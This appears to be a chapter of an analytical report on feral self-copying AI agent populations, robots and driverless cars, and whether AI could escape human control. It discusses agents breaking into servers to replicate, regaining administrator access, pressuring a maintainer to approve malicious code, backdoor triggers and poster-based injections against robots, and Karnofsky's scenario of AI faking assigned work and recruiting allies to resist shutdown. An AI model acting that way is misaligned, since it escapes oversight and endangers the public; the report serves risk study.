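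Scarcity can limit a population in a similar way. If suitable computers run short only after the population is large, the threshold doesn't change and the population eventually levels off. Scarcity matters more if the room gained from each success doesn't increase in proportion to the size of the group. Suppose each break-in yields one server with room for 20 agents, however many took part. The population in the example would then level off at about 30, unless it split into groups that attacked different servers.

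The assumption about sharing is that agents explore different possibilities and pool what they find. Crawley and Tanaka relax it in three ways, using an example in which 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and the threshold is 463:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, as N^0.72, the threshold rises to 1,714.
- If a bottleneck makes useful work level off, the threshold rises to about 550, and a β below 0.026 would rule out growth altogether.
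- If large groups get in their own way, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. They add that agents could avoid this by leaving some members idle or splitting up.

Work could also grow faster than the population, if each discovery helps many agents, and the threshold would then fall.

There is little evidence about sharing in real attacks. Anthropic had 45 agents work together to search 15 software projects for security flaws and compared them with agents that worked separately. In the code that both groups searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw found. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where many agents can act before defenders respond and can use a flaw found in one place to decide where to look next.

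Two other assumptions in the paper need more attention. In the formula, a large enough group almost always succeeds, but some targets may have no usable weakness. If only 15% of targets had one, the success rate could never reach the 20% that growth requires in the example. The model also makes p depend on the number of agents now active, but not on what earlier agents learned. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access using material that other agents had left behind. A small population with good notes could therefore grow when a population of the same size without them would shrink.

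### What computer worms suggest

Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have spread on the internet since 1988. Moore, Shannon and Brown traced one in *Code-Red* that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. In the first version, every copy searched the same list of internet addresses, so the copies kept trying machines that were immune or already infected. A second version, essentially the same except that it gave each copy a different random list, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

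The Slammer worm spread much faster in January 2003. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Its growth slowed as the copies competed for bandwidth and ran out of new targets.

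Both worms fit the equation for agents that work alone. Each copy could spread without help from the others, so an outbreak could start from a few machines without reaching any threshold. Both worms also slowed as vulnerable machines became scarce, a limit that Crawley and Tanaka's basic model leaves out.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry infers that self-copying AI would be held in check, as computer viruses have been. He considers viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, which descends from systems under human control but now replicates without it. Defenders and malware have competed for decades without a catastrophe or a final victory for either side, and he expects the same with feral AI, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt it down. The one exception he makes is a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can respond, but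 he considers this very implausible. He still thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, that it would be very hard to eliminate, and that self-replicating agents should likely be banned.

Boudry is right that defenders catch up "long before every computer in the world is infected", but the history of worms supports him less than it first appears. Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could before anyone began filtering its traffic, even though a patch had been available for months. Code-Red stopped spreading on July 19 because its author had programmed it to stop at midnight. It infected about 275,000 machines when it started again on August 1, and the share of patched machines rose from 32% to 64% only after that. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought its effects would have been far worse if it had. The damage therefore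 stayed limited partly because of choices made by the people who wrote the worms.

A better argument for Boudry's conclusion is the size of AI agents. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade Research's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs expensive chips. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in those tests, so even if every attempt worked, agents would spread only about as fast as Code-Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. They would also have far fewer machines to spread to.

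But a patch that stops a worm with one fixed method of attack may not stop an agent, which can look for another weakness. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm that does this with freely available AI models. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it compromised nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week, with no human involvement. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* adds that the worm can take over the computing power of the machines it infects, and that the tests took place in an isolated laboratory.

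Because agents can also collaborate, defenses that are strong enough against 50 agents may fail against 500 of the same kind. A population could therefore outpace defenders without the rapid self-improvement that Boudry regards as the only serious danger. This growth may be slow, though. The thousand agents in the example grow by about 10% a round, and if a round takes a week, defenders have well over a month before the number doubles. A threshold would also make a feral population easier to eliminate than Boudry expects. Defenders would only have to find enough copies to push the population below the threshold, after which it would shrink under the existing pressure. This assumes that the survivors aren't the ones best at hiding.

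Boudry's arms race seems the more likely outcome for agents as large as today's. But it depends on defenders responding faster as a population grows, and in 2001 and 2003 they mostly responded after the worms had spread.

### Enlarging populations gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing," in which AI companies increase the number of agents they deploy in stages. Before each increase, a company would run larger groups in a controlled environment and measure how their success at hacking or copying themselves to outside computers changes with group size. It would then estimate the threshold size at which groups succeed and keep its deployments below it. The company would have to repeat the estimate for each new model, since more capable agents need fewer partners to succeed.

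Companies already deploy far more agents than they have publicly tested in this way. OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to Crawley and Tanaka, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Extrapolating from small tests can't fill this gap. Suppose a company knows that ten agents succeed 5% of the time, and tests groups of 20 a hundred times. In the example above, the groups would succeed about 11 times. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%, so it fits both a threshold of 23 agents and one too high to matter. Groups of 1,000 would give a much clearer answer, because they would succeed in about 40% of attempts. This is a good reason to test at close to the planned scale, despite the cost.

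Even then, a company could measure only p(N) in a sealed test, because κ and μ depend on how many suitable computers other organizations leave exposed and how quickly they notice an intruder. The company also can't control how many agents other people run from open weights.

Only agents that work together count toward the threshold, so the number deployed isn't quite the right number to limit either. In July, only a minority of the agents that OpenAI launched worked together. In the worked example, ten groups of 50 agents would each shrink if they had no contact, while a single group of 500 would grow. Keeping groups apart might therefore achieve much of what pacing does while interfering less with useful work. But this would require the separation to hold, and OpenAI's separation failed in July.

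## How AI comes to act in the physical world

Most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 changed only files, accounts and other software. The gloves and tomatoes Mona ordered did reach a real café, but people carried them there. Software can cause physical effects in several ways, some of which require far more skill than others.

### Routes from software to physical effect

An agent with money can act in the physical world most easily by hiring people. Luna runs its store mostly by writing messages, because human clerks handle the stock and the customers. An agent could also persuade or trick someone into helping. In both cases, a person does the physical work and may notice something wrong and refuse. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, define physical AI as systems that act on the world directly, which excludes agents that act through people.

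Much equipment already takes commands over a network. An agent with the right login can unlock a door or turn off a building's heating much as it edits a calendar. In an automated laboratory, machines measure and mix liquids according to a file of instructions, so an agent that writes the file chooses the experiment. Staff usually load the chemicals. The agent needs no dexterity because the equipment's makers have already solved the problem of movement, but each machine does only the few things it was built for.

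Robots, driverless vehicles and drones can give AI more ways to act in the physical world. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of these machines are already in use, and compare them to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be AI. Their number doesn't show how much AI could do with them, because a robot vacuum cleaner can only vacuum, even when connected to the best AI model. A machine that could do most of what a person does with two hands would be much more useful and much harder to control.

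### From camera images to movement

Researchers first used language models in robots to plan tasks. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 that broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag". Other software then had to turn each step into movement, which proved to be the bigger obstacle.

A year later, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. The resulting model, RT-2, received a camera image and an instruction, and output numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Researchers call this type of model a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

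A widely studied recent VLA is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. If someone tells a robot that runs on it to clear the table, roughly the following happens:

1. Software cuts the camera images into small patches and converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers.
2. The part of the model that began as a language model processes these numbers and outputs the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
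3. A smaller network, called the action expert, produces a "chunk" of movement, a series of target positions for every joint over about the next second.
4. Ordinary control software compares each target with the joint's actual position and adjusts the motors, many times a second.
5. The cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

This is the same loop that a software agent goes through, with movements in place of tool calls.

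The action expert doesn't write out its targets one after another, as a language model writes words. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with a chunk of random numbers and improves the whole chunk in small steps:

x(s + δ) = x(s) + δ · v(x(s), s, o)

Here x is the chunk, o is the information from the cameras and the instruction, and v is the direction of change that the network has learned. The variable s runs from 0, where the chunk is pure noise, to 1, where it is ready to use. Suppose the target for one joint is 30 degrees and the random starting value is 10. The direction is then +20, and with ten steps (δ = 0.1) the value rises by 2 degrees per step until it reaches 30.

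To train the network, developers mix a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε to get s·a + (1 − s)·ε. They then adjust the network until its output for this mixture is close to a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a model that learned the average would reach straight into the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to a reach around the left side and others to a reach around the right.

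### Why planning and movement are often separate

The large models that are best at planning are usually too slow to control movement. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and could output only one to three commands a second, according to Williams. Even at three commands a second, a dropped glass would fall about half a meter between one command and the next. GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, has to stop for seconds at a time before its next movement. Many designs therefore use a large model that runs occasionally to choose the next step and a small one that runs constantly to carry it out. The small model can also fit on board the robot, so it can keep running if the internet connection fails while the robot is holding something.

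A drawback of this division is that a planner can choose a sensible step without information about whether the robot's hands can manage it. In a simulated test that the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) describes in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model correctly identified a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

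### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Nobody had collected anything similar for movement, so robot companies have to make their own data. Typically, a person steers a robot through a task while software records the camera images and joint positions, and a model learns to imitate the recording. This is slow because each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's and a robot's time.

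Developers supplement these recordings with other data. Alt and colleagues report that 97.6% of π0.5's training examples came from a mixture that included data from other kinds of robots, web images paired with questions, and steps labeled by hand. They credit this mixture, as well as the underlying language model, for π0.5's ability to work in kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in its training data.

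A company with an unusual robot or task can fine-tune a general model on a smaller set of its own recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service for this in October. Customers upload their data, and Physical Intelligence trains the model and runs it on its own servers. A robot that uses the service therefore depends on a distant computer, like a software agent that runs on a closed model.

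Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is recording people to try to avoid needing so many robots. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), reports that Figure's dataset, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. That equals the output of about 2,100 people recording themselves around the clock.

### Why handling objects has lagged behind software work

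Besides having little data to learn from, robots practice more slowly than software agents. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again a hundred times in an afternoon without breaking anything. A robot's attempts take as long as the physical task does, and if it breaks a plate, someone has to clean up before it can try again. Simulators help, but they reproduce friction and soft materials imperfectly.

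Alt and colleagues observe that safety in driverless cars is mostly about not hitting things, whereas most household and factory tasks require contact. A camera image may not show how heavy a pan is or how slippery its handle is, and a few millimeters can decide whether a part fits. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) shows how much this matters. In its tests, π0.5 took meat off a simulated grill in every attempt and closed a jar in 87% of them, but it screwed in a light bulb only 53% of the time and never fitted a ring onto a square peg, although it had been trained on all four tasks.

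Small changes in the surroundings also cause trouble. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) trained π0.5 in tidy simulated scenes, then tested it both there and in scenes with random variations. Its success rate at lifting a pot fell from 80% in the tidy scenes to 5% in the varied ones. Across fifteen short tasks, the average fell from about 49% to 17%. But success rose sharply on two tasks, pressing an alarm clock (9% to 71%) and pressing a bell (3% to 64%), so the average should be treated with some caution.

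Results with real robots vary just as widely. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model called VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of short, familiar one-armed tasks and 72% of two-armed tasks, with only ten attempts at each task. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a model succeeded in 27% of attempts at eight tasks under conditions outside its training. It put bread on a plate 73% of the time but never shook pepper the requested number of times. The robots and tasks differ too much to show a trend, but a robot's success rate means little without knowing how familiar the task was.

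Errors add up over long chores. If a robot puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will clear a room of fourteen toys only about 56% of the time.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Figure recently tested humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version not trained on human behavior, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

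腾讯科技 reports that Figure gave no credit for partly finished work, so a living room counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to the model.

However, the robots had practiced all three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether a learned chore transfers to a new home. It provides little evidence about whether a robot could take on a new chore. Figure also picked the chores and ran the test itself. The jump from 9% to 56% is still strong evidence that robots can learn something useful from recordings of people, because the two versions had the same design and the same training on the chores. But 56% is too low for an owner to rely on the robot without checking every room afterward.

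### Language models in control of robots

General language models have become better at controlling robots surprisingly quickly, although companies built them mainly for other work. In August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't operate a robot dog alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, which needed no human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the human teams had completed. Those teams were Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, and part of the challenge was getting unfamiliar software to work, which is where a coding agent has its biggest advantage. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from solving robotics.

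GPT-6 Astra, released in September, went further by specifying where a gripper should move. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several ways of using Astra with a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for conventional robot software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it managed 25% on the easier test. This suggests that a strong model may do better without the usual division between planning and movement. (Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells AI data and testing, and each attempt cost about $5.)

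Dedicated robot models still have an advantage in dexterity. In the RoboColiseum simulation, reported by 新智元, four leading language models beat the specialized models at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at more complicated handling, such as opening doors and pouring. The system also did better with a record of its earlier actions, getting a block into a box in all four layouts tested, compared with two without the record. In the two layouts where it failed, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

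A newer test found a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

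Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes reached the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models did best when the hard part was working out an answer and the movement was a simple press or push. Nearly all of them failed to handle cloth and crockery, which people handle without thinking.

It is hard to say how fast this gap will close. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, and language models now hold the top two places. By this measure, relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The ninefold rise is in the odds that the best model outscores an older one on the same test, so it does not mean that robots complete nine times as many tasks.

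On real robots, the top language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, including an average of nine failed attempts. A single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12.

Playground projects that the completion rate for these tasks could reach 90% within a year if the recent pace continues, or about 25% at the pace of the past two years. Three months of data is too little to tell which is closer, and Playground benefits from interest in the subject because it sells robot evaluations. It also thinks AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, because the newest models score well above what their coding ability would predict. If so, part of the sudden rise may be a one-time gain from attention to a neglected skill. Still, the slow progress before September is no longer a good reason to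 expect slow progress in the future.

### Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

Driverless taxis are the most developed case of AI that moves a large machine among the public. The worldwide commercial fleet had about 8,000 vehicles after more than doubling in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Waymo, the American leader, operated in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the company's fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Waymo reportedly also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in little more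 than two months.

The best public figures on driverless taxi use come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July through September, nearly half of them without a passenger.

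Waymo's driverless cars can get help from remote workers when their software cannot confidently determine how to proceed. A worker can answer a question or suggest a path, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo told a Senate inquiry that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of Waymo's remote workforce is in the Philippines.

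How often remote staff help is a better measure of autonomy than how many there are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies in the inquiry for refusing to disclose this. For Waymo in California, the regulator's data now provides much of the missing information. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about 4 per 100 rides, or one for every 206 miles. At least 96% of rides therefore had no such stop. The total averages about 73 stops an hour across the state, which a staff of 70 could plausibly handle along with those in other states.

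Remote workers advise a car for only a few seconds every 206 miles, but usually when the software is least reliable. They therefore play a larger part in the difficult decisions than in the driving as a whole. Their advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although Waymo says its software can reject bad suggestions.

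Communication delay is another concern. Messages take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between Waymo's cars and its American staff, and about 250 for its overseas staff. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's staff only give advice, and nobody has established how much delay would make that dangerous. The finding applies more directly to Tesla, whose staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies design their cars to stop safely, usually at the side of the road, if they can't reach a helper in time.

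### Robots, drones and the meaning of a fleet count

Other machines depend on people in different ways, so adding them all together would misrepresent how much AI acts alone.

| Machine | What its software decides | What people do from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Steering, braking and most choices on the road | Advise, at about 4 stops per 100 rides in California |
| Tesla taxi | Steering, braking and most choices on the road | Can also drive slowly; Tesla does not disclose how often they help |
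| Figure humanoid in the home trials | Every movement in a familiar chore | Nothing in a successful trial |
| Conventional factory robot | Almost nothing, since it repeats a program | Usually nothing |
| Piloted military drone | How to stay level | Steer it and choose the target |
| Target-following military drone | How to reach a target that a person has chosen | Steer it until then and choose the target |
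| Target-selecting military drone | Which target to attack, within limits that people set | Launch it and sometimes approve or cancel an attack |

Factories have millions of industrial robots, many of which work behind safety fences. Humanoid robots are supposed to do more varied work without a fence, but Salvador describes them as still in factory pilots and home trials. A video of a humanoid folding laundry is weak evidence of autonomy, because it may not show whether someone with a headset and controllers is moving the arms.

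Military drones are the hardest for outsiders to classify, because the same airframe can carry any of the three kinds of software in the table and armed forces rarely publish how many drones have each kind. Radio jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to automate, since a drone that needs a pilot becomes useless when it loses its signal, while one that can follow a target by itself can carry on. A driverless taxi that loses contact with its helpers can pull over and wait, but the makers of an attack drone often want it to continue.

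## How physical action changes the risks

Pulling over is usually a good response when a driverless car is in trouble, but in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, it made an accident worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise. According to the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. After the taxi stopped, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to get the car out of traffic, which dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the pedestrian was seriously injured.

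Cruise traced the error to collision-detection software that all 950 of its driverless cars shared, and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. NHTSA closed its investigation after the recall (*ODI Resume*, 2025), by which time Cruise had gone out of business. The agency had reviewed five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had taken evasive action. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty because it had omitted what happened after the first impact from two reports to NHTSA.

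Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. At the rate Waymo drove in California last summer, such a fault would cause a collision once every one to nine months.

### Injury, speed and consent

Mistakes online can also be serious, and some, such as leaking a patient record, can't be undone. But physical mistakes more often injure people and usually leave less time for someone to step in.

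| Place | Example of a wrong action | Time to step in | Can anyone undo it? | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | An agent deletes a database | Seconds to days | Often, if there is a backup | The owner and people whose data it held |
| Kitchen | A robot hands a knife to a toddler | Seconds | Not an injury | The household and its guests |
| Street | A car pulls over with a pedestrian in the way | A second or less | Not an injury | Anyone nearby |
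| Factory | A robot arm moves while a worker is within reach | A second or less | Not an injury | Workers, usually with training and a safety fence |

Alt and colleagues, who give the knife example, point out that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, so a robot could hand over the knife while meeting every limit on speed and force.

A collision in Santa Monica shows how little a remote worker can do in an emergency. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how a 9-year-old hurried into the road between two stopped cars near an elementary school on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote worker would need about 1.3 seconds to intervene, one second to react and the rest for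 the signal to travel to the worker and back. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers about ten meters in that time. The remote worker in this case called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Asking a person to confirm a step works for a bank transfer, but a collision like this one happens too quickly.

Investigators haven't determined the cause, and a human driver might have hit her too. The Waymo car was empty, so only people outside it could have been hurt, and they had not chosen to use the service.

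People on the street don't agree to the risk from human drivers either, and driverless cars may reduce their total risk. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's software has kept changing, so older versions drove many of those miles. Waymo also made the comparison itself. Still, a difference this large is good evidence that the cars have been safer on average.

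### One fault in many machines

Self-driving cars can all fail at once, a problem human drivers mostly don't have, and an average failure rate can hide this risk. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one car fails each day and the city can cope. If they all fail from the same cause, all 1,000 fail together once every nearly three years on average. The average number of failures per mile is the same in both cases.

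On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at once in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. There were minor collisions but no injuries. A safety stop makes sense when one car has a fault, but it can block an ambulance when a hundred cars stop at once.

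Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with highway construction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones at least 13 times. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), NHTSA considered every recalled car to have the fault. Waymo made changes and began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered the same construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state ordered the driverless cars off its freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides everywhere else.

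One good update to shared software can correct a whole fleet, which is a large advantage because nobody can do that for human drivers. But a company may believe it has fixed a fault when it hasn't. By November 2025, Waymo had updated its cars to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing the fix in 2,895 cars because most of the violations happened after the update.

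At least one of those later violations followed a remote worker's wrong answer. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had correctly stopped before it requested remote help, while five other vehicles passed the same bus.

### The RAND argument

Vermeer and colleagues at the American research organization RAND worry that someone could cause a shared failure on purpose. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

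In their scenario, an attacker exploits a weakness shared by many robots to send them malicious instructions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, then lets each robot carry out the instructions whatever its surroundings. Without AGI, the attacker would need a huge staff to steer thousands of machines. The attacker could be a criminal group, a state or a rogue AI. In their worst example, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach endangers a million people and disrupts a third of US container shipping.

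The argument depends on several assumptions:

- AGI exists and the attacker can use it. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive.
- The robots are mobile and dexterous enough to do serious damage.
- The robots have enough computing power on board to run such a model, or the attacker can control them from elsewhere.
- One weakness reaches a large number of robots, and the authorities can't regain control quickly.

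The second assumption is doubtful for most robots in use today, since a software update can't add hands to a robot that lacks them. The third is also demanding, since the largest models need more than one server to run. An attacker could run the model in a data center and send commands over a network, but defenders could then cut the connection. The last assumption is hard to meet across millions of machines from many manufacturers.

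Driverless cars fit the argument better because they are heavy and fast, they can do damage without hands, and thousands of them run the same software. The warning seems reasonable for a large fleet of identical cars but premature for the world's robots as a whole. It would apply more widely if a few companies supplied most humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues are especially concerned that those companies might be Chinese.

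Vermeer and colleagues recommend making robots safe by design, then adding security requirements, and finally using liability, regulation and some bans. Their main principle is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. For example, a robot that cares for the elderly might have limited grip strength. Robots would accept software updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorized station, and no AGI could write or download a robot's control software without human approval. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to shut down. They would also ban armed, generally capable robots that run on AGI from all civilian use. They want a dedicated authority, as aviation has.

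They concede that robots' benefits will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that most restrictions on robots' abilities would do some economic harm. Inspectors would also struggle to check so many machines.

Two of the proposals have further problems. One would keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrower software instead. But robotics is moving in the opposite direction, and in Toropov's tests GPT-6 Astra did far better when it controlled the robot's movements directly. The other would give each robot an encrypted wireless channel through which authorized people could steer it away from danger. Alt and colleagues point out that permanent connections to robots create security and privacy risks. An intruder with the right credentials could also use the channel. Updating robots by cable instead wouldn't protect them against faulty or malicious updates from the manufacturer.

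### Security flaws in real robots

Researchers have already demonstrated the break-in that the RAND argument requires, though on a small scale. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported a hidden way into robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree replied that its newer robot dog and its humanoids were more secure and did not have this weakness, but by September researchers had found another flaw that did affect them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that this flaw gave an attacker complete control and that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help.

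In August 2026, another researcher published a way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) covers this and several other robot flaws, some still unfixed, but describes the practical risk to most households as small. Attacks that exploit these two later Unitree flaws work only within Bluetooth range, so an infection would spread most easily where robots work close together, such as in a warehouse.

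Attackers can also target the AI model itself. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment in which computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in a model, so that a secret code word could make a robot act dangerously. A trigger planted in a popular open-weight model could affect every robot running that model. Text in a robot's surroundings can also mislead it, much as a malicious post can mislead a software agent. In trials that Alt and colleagues cite, text on posters and bags got past robots' safety mechanisms.

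These experiments make it hard to assume that robot manufacturers will keep intruders out, though they don't show that an advanced AI could coordinate thousands of captured robots.

### Whether people could just switch AI off

Many people doubt that AI could be a serious threat without robots, because its owners could turn off the computers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky responds by asking whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they worked together. He sets aside whether they would want to.

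Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can affect Earth only through the internet. The AI systems could make money, operate machines remotely and recruit human allies by persuasion, blackmail or sincere promises. These allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities might see only ordinary human property. Or the AI systems could stay on a company's servers and fake signs that they were doing their assigned work. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would hinder them, but expects a large population to find somewhere safe from it.

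Parts of this are no longer hypothetical, since Luna and Mona already pay people to do physical work. The incidents of July 2026 give mixed support to the rest. Switching agents off worked, as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped immediately when their runs were ended. But someone has to know there is a reason to switch them off, and two weeks earlier OpenAI's on-call staff had decided to let a similar run continue. Human helpers are also less reliable than Karnofsky's scenario requires. The open-source maintainer refused when an agent pressed for approval of malicious code, and any of the hundreds of people a plot depends on could report it.

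Switching AI systems off would become harder as people came to rely on them. Waymo could pause its freeway rides because its cars could take other roads. A hospital that had replaced most of its porters and pharmacists with robots couldn't stop them so easily. Alt and colleagues expect people to lose the practical knowledge needed to take over. Shutting down a fleet of robots might also require someone to visit each warehouse or home. A robot that runs its model on board keeps working after its owner closes the account, at least until its battery runs out.

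Karnofsky's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that AI without bodies is harmless. It doesn't show that AI could do without people, because nearly every step it describes relies on human allies or on an economy that humans keep running. An AI that killed or disabled those people would soon have nobody to repair its computers.

### What one data center needs

AI would have material independence if it could get power, chips, repairs and new factories without human labor. This is much harder than paying for itself, because a self-sustaining agent can buy computing power from a company whose employees do the physical work.

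If the power grid fails, a data center's generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two, after which somebody has to deliver more. Technicians also have to replace broken parts, since software can usually work around a failed chip but can't install a new one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

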